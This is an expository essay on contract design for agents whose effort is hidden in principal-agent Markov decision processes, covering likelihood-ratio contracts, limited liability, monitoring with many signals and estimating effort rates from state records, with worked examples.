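# Hidden effort in principal-agent Markov decision processes

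## An agent whose effort is hidden in a Markov decision process

In a principal-agent problem, the principal collects the rewards of a task, while the agent does the work and bears its cost. If the principal cannot see what the agent does, she can base his pay only on the results. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard, and much of contract theory studies payment rules that cope with it. In the classical models, the agent makes a single choice that leads to a single result. A principal-agent Markov decision process extends these models to an agent who acts repeatedly in a system whose state changes as he acts, where the principal sees the states but not the actions.

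Machine maintenance is the standard example. In *Optimal Contract for Machine Repair and Maintenance*, Tian, Sun and Duenyas consider an owner who hires a contractor to keep a machine running. The machine is either up or down, both parties can see which, and it earns revenue only while it is up. The contractor's effort makes breakdowns rarer and repairs quicker, but it costs him money, for example in staffing, and the owner cannot observe it. She cannot infer it from a breakdown either, because well-maintained machines also fail and neglected ones sometimes keep running. She can, however, tie payments to changes in the machine's condition and set them so that the contractor is better off making the effort.

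### A single hidden choice

The one-shot problem comes first, since every step of the longer one contains a copy of it. In the formulation that Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give, the agent picks an action $a$ from a finite set. The action costs him $c(a) \ge 0$, and at least one action is free. It leads to outcome $o$ with probability $q(o \mid a)$, and the outcome is worth $r(o)$ to the principal. Before he chooses, she offers a contract, which is a list of payments $p(o)$, one for each outcome. Neither party minds risk, so each cares only about averages:

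$$\text{agent: } \sum_o q(o \mid a)\,p(o) - c(a), \qquad \text{principal: } \sum_o q(o \mid a)\,\big(r(o) - p(o)\big).$$

The payment cancels when the principal's and agent's expected payoffs are added, leaving the expected reward minus the cost of the action. A contract therefore determines both how large this total is, through the action it leads the agent to choose, and how the two parties divide it.

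Payments cannot be negative, so money never flows from the agent to the principal. This restriction is called limited liability. The agent also has an action that costs him nothing, so he can always guarantee himself a payoff of at least zero. He therefore never has a reason to reject the contract, and the model needs no separate participation constraint.

A contract is incentive compatible for an action if no other action would give the agent more. To find the best contract, the principal can take each action in turn, work out the cheapest contract that makes the agent choose it, and then compare the results. For a given action $a$ the cheapest contract solves a linear program:

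$$\min_{p \ge 0} \; \sum_o q(o \mid a)\,p(o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_o q(o \mid a)\,p(o) - c(a) \;\ge\; \sum_o q(o \mid a')\,p(o) - c(a') \;\text{ for every } a'.$$

At the solution, the agent is often exactly indifferent between two actions. The usual convention is that he then chooses the one the principal prefers. This is harmless because a tiny extra payment would normally make him strictly prefer that action.

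*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show the loss caused by hidden action. The agent can go "left" at a cost of 0.8 or "right" for free. The outcome is L with probability 0.9 after left and 0.1 after right, and R otherwise. The principal values L at 14/9 and R at zero, so left brings her 1.4 on average and right about 0.16.

Suppose first that she could see the action. She would pay 0.8 for left and nothing for right, and keep 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. Now hide the action. With payments $p_L$ and $p_R$, the agent goes left only if

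$$0.9\,p_L + 0.1\,p_R - 0.8 \;\ge\; 0.1\,p_L + 0.9\,p_R,$$

which simplifies to $p_L - p_R \ge 1$. The cheapest way to open a gap of 1 without a negative payment is to pay 1 for L and nothing for R. That costs the principal 0.9 on average. She keeps 0.5, and the agent is left with 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, a rent above the cost of his effort. The rent equals what he would get by going right under the same contract and hoping for a lucky L. She has to match that temptation to keep him from giving in to it.

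All of this loss comes from limited liability. If the principal could fine the agent 0.1 after R and pay him 0.9 after L, the gap would still be 1, the agent would still go left, and the average payment would be 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.8, the same as with visible effort. Another route to the same result, which Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes as renting the technology to the agent, is to let him keep the whole reward in return for a fixed fee. Here the fee would be 0.6, and he would owe it even after an R. As Tian and colleagues remark of the maintenance problem, a principal without the constraint can in effect sell the agent the enterprise, and the incentive problem becomes trivial. (This works because the agent does not mind risk. If he did, he would want compensation for gambling on L, and hidden action would be costly even with fines.)

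With L worth 14/9, the rent only transfers 0.1 from the principal to the agent, but when L is worth less, the rent can also prevent worthwhile effort. Going left raises the chance of L by 0.8 and costs the agent 0.8, so it increases the two parties' total payoff whenever L is worth more than 1. But the principal must pay 0.9 to get the agent to go left, and prefers to pay nothing unless L is worth more than 1.125. When L is worth between 1 and 1.125, the agent therefore doesn't go left, even though doing so would increase the total.

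### States, actions and payments over time

A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated choice in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a number of steps $H$. If the decision-maker takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s, a)$. In an ordinary MDP, one party chooses the actions, puts in the effort they require and receives the rewards.

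The principal-agent version splits that party in two. The agent chooses the action and bears its cost $c_h(s,a)$. The principal receives a reward $r_h(s,s')$ when the system moves from $s$ to $s'$, and offers a contract that pays the agent $p_h(s') \ge 0$ if the next state is $s'$. In the maintenance problem $S$ contains "up" and "down", $A$ contains "effort" and "no effort", and the reward is the revenue from a machine that is up. The notation here follows Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*. One step runs as follows:

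1. Both parties see the current state $s_h$, and the principal offers a contract $p_h$ that names a payment for every possible next state.
2. The agent chooses an action $a_h$ and bears the cost $c_h(s_h,a_h)$.
3. The system moves to a new state $s_{h+1}$ with probability $P_h(s_{h+1} \mid s_h,a_h)$, and both parties see it.
4. The principal collects $r_h(s_h,s_{h+1})$ and pays $p_h(s_{h+1})$.

The next step starts from $s_{h+1}$, usually with a different contract. In the version that Bollini and colleagues use, the principal recommends an action along with each contract. The agent can ignore the recommendation, and the principal never learns what he did, so her record of the past contains only what she recommended.

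The principal's reward depends on the two states and not on the action, because she could otherwise infer the action from her reward and base the agent's pay on it. In a standard MDP with rewards for states and actions, the state reached after the final action doesn't matter. It matters here because, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, the principal can base the final payment only on that state.

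Over all $H$ steps, the agent's expected payoff $U$ and the principal's expected payoff $V$ are

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} p_h(s_{h+1}) - c_h(s_h,a_h)\right], \qquad V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,s_{h+1}) - p_h(s_{h+1})\right].$$

The averages are over the starting state and the transitions, whose probabilities depend on the agent's actions. Payments cancel when we add $V$ and $U$, as in the one-shot problem, so $V = R - C - U$, where $R$ and $C$ are a plan's total expected reward and total expected cost. Once the principal has chosen the plan she wants the agent to follow, her remaining problem is to make $U$ as small as possible while he still prefers to follow it.

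Unlike in a series of separate one-shot problems, the agent is farsighted and maximises $U$ as a whole rather than his pay at the current step. As the left-right example shows, a contract may have to leave him a rent. If some states offer larger rents than others, he has a reason to steer towards them, even through an action that looks worse for him at the current step. A contract that would work on a short-sighted agent can therefore fail on him, while he can sometimes be motivated by one that would pay a short-sighted agent too little.

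### Who knows what

Both parties observe the state, but only the agent observes his action. Everything else in the basic model is common knowledge: both know the costs, rewards and transition probabilities, and the agent sees the contract before he acts. Models differ on how far the principal can commit in advance to later contracts.

The papers do not all mean the same thing by "private". Wu and colleagues let the principal observe the action after she has paid. They argue that a content platform could ask its creators how long they had worked, and the creators would have no motive to lie as long as their pay did not depend on the answer. Payment still cannot depend on the action, so the incentive problem is unchanged, but observing the action greatly helps a principal who is trying to learn about the agent. They note that if she could not observe it, she could repeat the same contract until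 she could infer from the transitions, with enough confidence, which action it induced, but this would take more rounds.

The principal and agent may also disagree about the transition probabilities. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent his own, possibly wrong, transition model. He chooses actions using that model, but what the principal actually pays depends on the true probabilities. A contract may therefore look generous to him but cost her little if it pays for a transition that he thinks is likely and she knows is rare.

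### Separate outcomes or next states

The model takes two forms in these papers. Ivanov and colleagues separate the outcome from the state. The agent's action produces an outcome, the contract bases payment on that outcome, and the outcome determines the next state, perhaps with further randomness. In the papers by Bollini, Wu and their co-authors, the outcome is the next state.

| | Separate outcomes | Next state as outcome |
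| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of an action | outcome $o$ with probability $\mathcal{O}(o \mid s,a)$, then state $s'$ with probability $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,o)$ | state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$ |
| Payment | $b(o)$ | $p_h(s')$ |
| Principal's reward | $r^p(s,o)$ | $r_h(s,s')$ |
| Agent's burden | a negative reward $r(s,a)$ | a cost $c_h(s,a)$ |

To go from the right-hand column to the left, we take the outcome to be the next state, so each outcome leads to its own state with certainty. To go the other way, we include the outcome in the state, because two outcomes may lead to the same state and a principal who could pay only on the original state would lose information. For example, if the outcome is an inspection report and the state is the machine's condition, the new state is the condition together with the latest report. After action $a$ in state $s$, the pair $(o,s')$ occurs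 with probability $\mathcal{O}(o \mid s,a)\,\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,o)$.

In the enlarged model a contract can pay on $s'$ as well as on $o$, but this doesn't help the principal within a step. Once the outcome is fixed, the next state has the same distribution whatever the agent did, so she can replace the payments for $(o,s')$ by their average over $s'$ without changing the expected payment for any action. Ivanov and colleagues call their version technically more general because it allows chance in both stages. This is right if the set of states is held fixed, but the translation removes the difference by adding states. A rule that depends only on the current state can now also depend on the latest outcome. This gives it one step of memory, which is valuable to a principal who can commit in advance.

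### Where the model comes from

The hidden-action model took its modern form in the 1970s, in work by James Mirrlees and in Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). Holmström suggested that his numerical example could describe a machine repairman whose effort sets the expected time to the next breakdown. Hidden action is costly in his model because the agent is risk-averse, not because of limited liability. *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) introduced the procedure of finding the best way to induce each action separately, using a convex program that becomes the linear program above when the agent is risk-neutral. *Performance-Based Incentives in a Dynamic Principal-Agent Model* (Plambeck and Zenios, 2000) joined the principal-agent problem to a Markov decision process, with payments that depend on observed transitions and a two-state "maintenance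 problem" as the example. The agent in that model is risk-averse and can borrow, so he may run up debts after a bad spell. The model with limited liability and a risk-neutral, farsighted agent dates from 2024, when three groups of computer scientists published versions of it within months of one another. Ivanov's group had networks of AI agents in mind, Wu's had online platforms that depend on independent creators, and Bollini's concentrated on how hard the best contracts are to compute. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) studies a closely related two-stage model in which the principal sees an intermediate state but earns a reward only at the end.

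### What "inferring effort" can mean

A principal who wants to infer effort may be asking which action the agent took, with the record of states as evidence. In the basic model she already knows the answer, because she knows the agent's costs and wrote the contract. In the left-right example, if the contract pays 1 for L, she knows that he goes left, and an R means only that he was unlucky. An observer who instead began by thinking left and right equally likely would put the probability of left at 0.9 after seeing L. The best contract still pays more for results that are more probable under the action the principal wants than under the alternative, as if she were drawing inferences. Holmström's lecture calls this surprising, since there is in fact "nothing to infer". In a footnote to the 1979 paper, Holmström had already conceded that the inferential reading was not quite accurate, but he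 kept it because it matched how people reason in practice. Estimating past actions becomes a real problem when the observer does not know the agent's costs, or doubts that he always chooses what is best for himself.

She may instead want to predict which action a contract will induce. She can calculate this from the costs and probabilities, without any observations. If she cut the payment for L from 1 to 0.95, left would be worth 0.055 to the agent and right 0.095, so he would go right. The calculation is harder over many steps, because the agent's choice today depends on every contract he expects later, but she still doesn't need to estimate his action from data.

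The principal may also not know the costs and probabilities, in which case she has to learn them from how the agent responds. Wu and colleagues consider this the realistic case for platforms, where the freelancers and creators know their trade and the designer of the system does not. In the left-right example, a patient principal could learn them by offering different payments for L, many times each. L would occur a tenth of the time when the payment was below 1 and nine tenths of the time when it was above 1. These two frequencies give her the probabilities. Multiplying their difference, 0.8, by the payment at which the jump occurs gives her the extra cost of going left. Learning is harder with more actions, because to set the right payments for the action she wants, she also needs to know the probabilities of the actions she does not want, which the agent never takes under a good contract.

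## What a transition says about effort, and why payment follows the evidence

Take again the observer of the left-right example who knows neither the agent's costs nor his contract, and who begins by thinking left and right equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds after an outcome $o$ are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of $o$ under one action divided by its probability under the other:

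$$\frac{\Pr(\text{left}\mid o)}{\Pr(\text{right}\mid o)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{left})}{\Pr(\text{right})}\times\frac{q(o\mid\text{left})}{q(o\mid\text{right})}.$$

The ratio for L is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so one L turns even odds into 9 to 1, which is the probability of 0.9 given earlier. A second L makes the odds 81 to 1, a probability of 81/82, or about 0.988. The ratio for R is 1/9, so an L followed by an R returns the odds to even.

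Multiplying the ratios assumes that the agent took the same action both times. If he chose separately on each visit, the second L would be evidence only about his second choice. Estimating how often he chose each action would then be a separate statistical problem.

For long records it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. To compare two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in an MDP, the observer starts from the logarithm of her prior odds and adds one term for each transition:

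$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\pi\mid\text{record})}{\Pr(\pi'\mid\text{record})} = \ln\frac{\Pr(\pi)}{\Pr(\pi')}+\sum_{h}\ln\frac{P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,\pi_h(s_h))}{P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,\pi'_h(s_h))}.$$

Visits to states where both policies choose the same action add nothing to the total. In the left-right example, each L adds ln 9, about 2.2, and each R subtracts it. If the agent always chooses left, the total rises by an average of 0.8 × ln 9, about 1.76, per visit. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two outcome distributions, and it measures how quickly evidence builds up.

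The evidence about effort comes from transitions, not states. Take a machine that has a weekly chance of breaking down of 0.05 with effort and 0.2 without, and a weekly chance of being repaired of 0.5 with effort and 0.25 without. The likelihood ratio for effort is 0.25 for a breakdown, about 1.19 for another week of running, 2 for a repair and about 0.67 for another week out of order. Suppose the machine runs for two more weeks, breaks down in the third and is running again after the fourth. The product of the four ratios is about 0.7, which is weak evidence of neglect even though the machine was running at four of the five weekly checks.

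### Why she withholds pay from an agent who worked

Unlike this observer, the principal already knows that the agent goes left under the best contract, which pays him 1 for L. She still pays him nothing after an R, even though R occurs one time in ten when he goes left.

If she also paid 1 after R, out of fairness, the agent would receive 1 whatever he did, and if he expected this he would go right and save himself 0.8. To deter him, she has to set a low payment for R before he acts. Withholding the money after R is not a judgment on what he did. She also has to be bound to her promise to pay for L, because by the time L occurs he has already made the effort and she would gain by keeping the money. Radner (1985) notes in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* that in a one-off relationship, a principal who chose the payment only after seeing the result would pay nothing.

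Likelihood ratios enter the contract through its cost. If the principal promises one unit of pay for outcome $o$, this costs her $q(o\mid a)$ on average when the agent takes the intended action $a$. The same promise would bring him $q(o\mid a')$ on average if he took the alternative $a'$. Only the difference between these two amounts motivates him to choose $a$, so each unit she expects to spend on $o$ buys

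$$\frac{q(o\mid a)-q(o\mid a')}{q(o\mid a)} = 1-\frac{1}{\ell(o)}$$

units of incentive, where $\ell(o)$ is the likelihood ratio. A unit spent on L buys 8/9 of a unit of incentive. A unit spent on R destroys 8, because R is nine times as likely if he goes right. An observer estimating effort and a principal paying for it both compare the same two probabilities, and this is why the best contract looks like the result of an inference. Holmström's 1979 paper, where effort varies continuously and the agent dislikes risk, similarly interprets the corresponding quantity as a benefit-cost ratio.

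### The cheapest contract with two actions

Let the intended action cost $c$ and the alternative nothing, and let $x(o)=q(o\mid a)\,p(o)$ be the principal's average spending on outcome $o$. Her problem is

$$\min_{x\ge 0}\;\sum_o x(o)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_o x(o)\left(1-\frac{1}{\ell(o)}\right)\ge c.$$

Every unit of spending adds the same amount to the total, but a unit spent where $\ell(o)$ is highest buys the most incentive. So a risk-neutral agent should receive pay only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio. Writing $LR$ for that ratio,

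$$\text{expected payment}=\frac{c}{1-1/LR},\qquad \text{rent}=\frac{c}{1-1/LR}-c=\frac{c}{LR-1}.$$

In the left-right example, $LR=9$ and $c=0.8$, so the expected payment is 0.9 and the rent is 0.1, as before. The rent rises steeply as the evidence gets weaker. It equals the cost of effort when the ratio is 2, and ten times that cost when the ratio is 1.1. If some outcome can occur only after effort, the ratio is infinite and there is no rent.

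The value of an outcome to the principal does not appear in these formulas, so she may pay nothing for an outcome she likes. Dütting and colleagues give an example with three levels of effort:

| Effort | Cost | Chance of an outcome worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Full | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The best contract induces full effort by paying 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing otherwise. It pays nothing for the outcome worth 1, even though that outcome would prove that the agent had made some effort, because it is three times as likely after half effort as after full effort, and half effort is his tempting alternative under this contract. Full effort costs 1 more than half effort, and the likelihood ratio of the top outcome between the two is 5/3. The formula therefore gives an expected payment of 1/(1 −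 3/5) = 2.5, which leaves the agent 0.5 after his cost of 2.

When the agent has several tempting alternatives, the same formula holds with a mixture of them in place of $a'$. This follows from linear programming duality, which gives the weights of the mixture. The principal pays only for outcomes with the highest likelihood ratio against the mixture, and $c$ becomes the cost of the intended action minus the average cost of the mixture. The weights depend on all the costs and probabilities together, and Dütting and colleagues accordingly describe optimal contracts as often opaque and sensitive to small errors in what the principal knows.

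These formulas apply directly to the last step of a principal-agent MDP. At earlier steps the agent also considers his continuation value in each next state, which changes how much incentive the payments have to provide.

### When more information is worth having

An inspection report or a second sensor gives the principal another signal $y$ alongside the outcome $x$. According to the informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell published independently in 1979, she can write a better contract with $y$ exactly when $y$ carries information about the action beyond what $x$ already shows. The signal is worthless if the joint probability factorises as

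$$f(x,y\mid a)=g(x,y)\,h(x,a),$$

because the chance of each $y$, once we know $x$, is then the same for every action. Holmström's lecture uses burglary insurance as an example. If precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes, the customer should bear a fixed deductible after a break-in and the insurer should cover the rest, whatever the size of the loss.

The 1979 theorem assumes that the agent dislikes risk and that his cost of effort is separate from his utility of money. Effort varies continuously, and pay stays between fixed bounds. A change in effort alters the probabilities of outcomes smoothly, without making any outcome newly possible or impossible. The proof uses only the condition that small changes in effort do not benefit the agent. It also assumes that his best effort under the original contract is unique and lies strictly inside the permitted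 range. Holmström admitted that uniqueness was very hard to verify outside specific examples.

With just two actions and no binding limit on pay, the lecture gives the best contract $s(x)$ for an agent with utility of money $u$ as

$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))}=\lambda+\mu\left(1-\frac{1}{\ell(x)}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive constants. The bracket is the incentive that one unit of spending buys. The agent's dislike of risk makes it costly to put all his pay on one outcome, so his pay rises gradually with the likelihood ratio. Any signal that changes the ratio therefore changes the contract, and even a very noisy one has some value.

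At the opposite extreme, when the agent is risk-neutral and can pay fines, hidden effort does not reduce the principal's payoff, so she gains nothing from monitoring it, as Harris and Raviv (1979) found.

In the basic model here, the agent is risk-neutral but cannot pay fines, and only half of the principle holds. An uninformative signal is still worthless, because the principal can average the payments over it. But with two actions, an informative signal helps only if it raises the highest likelihood ratio. Suppose an inspector reports "clean" with probability 0.6 after left and 0.2 after right, whatever the outcome. If the principal orders an inspection after an L, the pair (L, clean) has a likelihood ratio of 9 × 3 = 27. Paying only for that pair cuts the rent from 0.1 to 0.8/26, about 0.03. If she orders one only after an R, the highest ratio she can get from the report is 1/3, for (R,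 clean). She would still pay the agent only for L, so she shouldn't spend anything on the report, even though it is informative. Holmström's 1979 paper suggests saving money by investigating only when the result is bad enough, and notes that this is common practice. This works for a risk-averse agent whose pay varies across bad outcomes, but not for a risk-neutral agent who already receives nothing after R.

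### Actions that no contract can induce

Suppose the agent in the left-right example has a third action, "middle". Right, middle and left then give L with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, at costs of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Let $g=p_L-p_R$ be the gap between the two payments. The agent prefers middle to right only if $0.4g\ge 0.5$, so the gap must be at least 1.25. He prefers middle to left only if $0.4g\le 0.3$, so the gap can be at most 0.75. No contract satisfies both conditions, so none can make him choose middle.

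The agent could flip a coin between right and left instead of choosing middle. He would still get L half the time, but at an average cost of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Any contract pays him the same on average either way, so flipping the coin leaves him better off by 0.1, and at least one of right and left must be better for him than middle. Allowing fines would not change this. Neither would the agent's concern for the future, since his continuation value also depends only on what both parties can see. If middle cost 0.35, the principal could induce it with any gap between 0.875 and 1.125.

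In general, as Hermalin and Katz showed in 1991, a contract can induce an action unless some mixture of the other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost to the agent. If every mixture that produces the same distribution costs him at least as much as the action, the principal can still make the action one of his best choices, though she may have to rely on him to break ties in her favour.

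Wu and colleagues assume a stronger condition, which they call $\lambda$-inducibility. For every action $a$ there must be a set of next states $E$ that is more likely under $a$ than under any other action by at least a margin $\lambda>0$. The principal can then induce $a$ by paying the same amount for every state in $E$:

$$p(s')=\max_{a'}\frac{c(a)-c(a')}{\lambda}\quad\text{for } s'\in E,\qquad p(s')=0\ \text{ otherwise}.$$

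In the original two-action example, L is the set for left, the margin is 0.8 and the payment is 0.8/0.8 = 1, which is again the best contract. With more actions or outcomes, this payment rule may cost more than necessary. The condition guarantees that the principal can induce every action whatever the costs are, so it excludes some cases where she could induce the action anyway. Middle fails the condition at any cost, since L is more likely after left and R is more likely after right, yet the principal can induce it when its cost is 0.35. The margin $\lambda$ also matters when she has to estimate the probabilities, because if it is small, she must pay more to be sure that an estimation error has not changed the agent's choice. For longer problems, Wu and colleagues offer a method that needs the condition to hold at every step and a slower one that needs it only for whole trajectories.

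### Many signals about one choice

If each transition is weak evidence of effort, the principal can wait and base pay on many transitions. How much she gains by waiting depends on whether the agent chooses effort once or repeatedly.

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, analyse an agent who chooses an action once, after which the principal receives $n$ independent signals about it. The agent dislikes risk, so the principal must pay him more on average when his pay is uncertain. They find that the amount by which her average payment exceeds what she would pay if she could see his action shrinks roughly like $e^{-Kn}$ for large $n$. Here $K$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the signals under a lower-effort action from those under the intended action, taken for the lower-effort action that is hardest to detect.

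A pass-fail contract, which has only two wages, shrinks the excess cost at the same rate as the best possible contract. The principal adds up the log-likelihood ratios and pays the high wage if the total passes a threshold. If she instead makes pay linear in the signals, the excess shrinks only like $1/n$. In their numerical example, visible effort would cost about 16.1. With 20 signals, the best linear contract would cost about 0.65 more than that according to their formulas, and the best pass-fail contract less than 0.004 more.

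The pass mark should be lenient. If an agent who works might still fail, he bears a risk, and the principal has to compensate him for it in advance. Passing an agent who shirked matters only because it makes shirking more attractive, and with many signals even a lenient test fails nearly all shirkers. In the left-right example, the principal should therefore set the mark just above one L in ten, although an agent who works gets nine in ten.

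This changes if the agent would earn a rent even when he shirks and receives the lowest wage, which Frick and colleagues call severe limited liability. Passing shirkers then raises the rent directly, so both kinds of mistake matter and the mark moves to the middle. For a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, the rent formula moves the mark further, to a record made up entirely of Ls, because that record has the highest likelihood ratio. The table below applies all three rules to the left-right example, with one choice and $n$ signals.

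| Agent | Passes if he gets | Each further signal divides the excess by about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dislikes risk, earns no rent | just over one L in ten | 5.8 |
| Dislikes risk, severe limited liability | more Ls than Rs | 1.7 |
| Risk-neutral, limited liability | only Ls | 9 |

The all-L contract is cheap for the principal but harsh on the agent. With 20 signals, an agent who worked would pass only 12% of the time, and she would have to pay him about 6.6 when he did. Such a contract seems unrealistic, and it is optimal only because in the model the agent is risk-neutral and pay has no upper limit.

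The agent's attitude to risk also affects which monitor the principal should buy. Frick and colleagues compare a monitor that flags 1% of honest workers and misses 20% of shirkers with one that flags 20% of honest workers and misses 1% of shirkers. With plenty of data and a risk-averse agent who earns no rent, the first is better, with a $K$ of 3.2 against 1.5, because it rarely flags someone who worked. By the rent formula, a principal facing a risk-neutral agent with limited liability should choose the second, because a clean report from it has a likelihood ratio of 80, compared with about 5 for the first.

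Frick and colleagues' results extend to signals that follow a Markov chain, as long as a single choice governs the whole chain. This would cover a contractor who decides once how well to maintain a machine. The results also hold if he revises his choice a fixed number of times while the number of signals between revisions grows. But in a principal-agent MDP, the agent usually chooses again before every transition. Frick and colleagues leave that case open because a single lapse then has too small an effect on the record for a statistical test to detect.

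### A new choice in every period

The principal can still review average performance over many periods. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, showed that a long but finite relationship can come close to efficiency if each party accepts a nearly optimal strategy. The 1985 paper used "review strategies" to remove this condition for patient parties whose relationship goes on forever.

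In the main version of that model, each period ends in success or failure, and the agent's effort sets the probability of success. He dislikes risk, so ideally he would receive a fixed wage and work hard enough to succeed at an efficient rate $\hat a$. The principal pays him that wage for $R$ periods whatever happens, then counts his successes. If he has at least $R\hat a-B$, where $B$ is a margin for bad luck, a new review period begins. If not, both sides revert for $M$ periods to the less efficient arrangement they would choose in a one-off relationship.

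The scheme works because luck averages out. The standard deviation of an honest agent's count grows in proportion to $\sqrt R$. Radner lets the margin $B$ grow faster than that but more slowly than $R$, for example as $R^{0.6}$. If $\hat a=0.9$ and $R=400$, an honest agent averages 360 successes with a standard deviation of 6, and the margin is about 36. With $R=10{,}000$, he averages 9,000 with a standard deviation of 30, and the margin is about 251. He is then even less likely to fail, while the permitted shortfall has fallen from 10% to under 3% of the expected count. Long reviews need patience, because a penalty far in the future does not deter an agent who cares mostly about the present. For any desired closeness to the efficient payoffs, some review length achieves it if both parties are patient enough.

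The principal also has to want to continue. If the agent is well ahead of his quota, he can safely ease off, so she would like to end the review early. He deters her by threatening to do only what is best for him in the short run if she stops paying the agreed wage.

The periods in Radner's proof are independent of one another, but in an MDP one breakdown can keep a machine out of action for weeks. If the principal counted good weeks, she would penalise the agent several times for the same bad luck. She could instead score each transition by its log-likelihood ratio, which allows for the state the machine was already in, though Radner's proof does not cover this method.

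Radner points out that under a review strategy, an agent who has met his quota or can no longer reach it has no reason to work until the next review. Holmström describes salespeople who respond to monthly targets by moving sales into the next month. Radner suggests sharing the proceeds of extra successes with the agent and lengthening the penalty for larger shortfalls, but could not say whether these changes would make the scheme as good as possible.

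If only the principal saw the results, she could hide the agent's running score so that he never knew when he could ease off. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) find that the benefit of this secrecy is limited. Under a condition on how well the signals distinguish actions, the remaining inefficiency shrinks as the parties become more patient, at a rate of the same order as when everyone sees the signals. In the basic principal-agent MDP, the principal can't hide the score because the agent sees every state and can work it out himself.

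## Estimating hidden choices from records of states

The likelihood ratios above help an observer decide between two accounts of what the agent did. If the agent chooses afresh each time he visits a state, the observer may instead want to know how often he works. She might be an economist studying old contracts or a new owner with a machine's log, and she has only the sequence of states. In the basic model the agent takes his best action every time, so in any one state he either always works or never works, unless he is indifferent. Empirical models let his choice vary by adding a private shock to the payoff of each action. For example, a maintenance contractor may be short of staff one week, which he knows before he chooses but the observer never learns.

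Let $w_h(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. In a long record, the observed frequency of each transition is

$$f_h(s'\mid s)=\sum_a w_h(a\mid s)\,P_h(s'\mid s,a).$$

This is a mixture of each action's transition distribution, weighted by the choice probabilities. The observer can measure the left-hand side and wants to estimate the weights.

### When she knows what each action does

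Suppose L follows 70% of visits in the left-right example. If the agent chooses left a fraction $w$ of the time, then $0.9w+0.1(1-w)=0.7$, so $w=0.75$. No value of $w$ would fit a long record with more than 90% or fewer than 10% Ls, so the observer would have to conclude that her probabilities were wrong.

The estimate is more precise when the two actions' probabilities of giving L differ more. In a record of 100 visits, the frequency of L has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Dividing this by 0.8, the difference between the two probabilities, gives a standard error of 5.7 points for the effort rate. If left and right gave L with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error would be around 50 points, too large for the record to be useful.

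With more actions, the weights are unique only if the transition distributions are affinely independent. This means that no distribution is a linear combination of the others with coefficients, possibly negative, that add up to 1. A distribution over $n$ next states has $n-1$ free probabilities, so at most $n$ distributions can be affinely independent. The observer therefore needs at least as many next states as actions to determine the weights uniquely.

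The action "middle", which gives L half the time, breaks this condition. A record with 70% Ls now fits an agent who goes left on 75% of visits and right on the rest, one who splits his visits evenly between left and middle, or any mixture of these two behaviors. More visits would not resolve the ambiguity, but another possible outcome might. For example, middle might lead to a third outcome N with probability 0.3, while the other actions never did. If N then followed 6% of visits, the agent must have chosen middle on 20% of them. The condition is stricter than the one for inducing an action because it does not depend on costs. A contract can induce middle if its cost to the agent is low enough, but middle cannot be distinguished from an even mix of left and right using a record of only Ls and Rs.

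An effort rate of 75% could also describe a population in which three quarters of the agents always choose left and the rest never do. The observer needs at least two visits by the same agent to distinguish these cases. Two Ls in a row occur 49% of the time if every agent chooses independently at each visit, and 61% of the time if there are two fixed types. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, study mixtures over types when the researcher observes the choices.

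### When she does not

If the observer doesn't know the probabilities, the same 70% fits many accounts:

| Chance of L with effort | Chance of L without effort | Effort rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 100% |

A second period narrows the possibilities a little. Suppose L follows 74% of visits early on and 50% later, while the effect of each action stays the same. The change in frequency equals the change in the effort rate multiplied by the difference between the chances of L under the two actions. That difference can't exceed 1, so the effort rate must have changed by at least 24 percentage points. With the original probabilities, it fell from 80% to 50%. But two periods give only two equations for four unknowns (the two effort rates and the two chances of L), and each further period adds one equation and one more unknown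 effort rate.

More possible next states don't solve the problem either. With two actions, every next-state distribution the principal observes lies on the line segment between the two actions' distributions, and she cannot tell how far that segment extends beyond the distributions in her record.

### Using the approach of the last period

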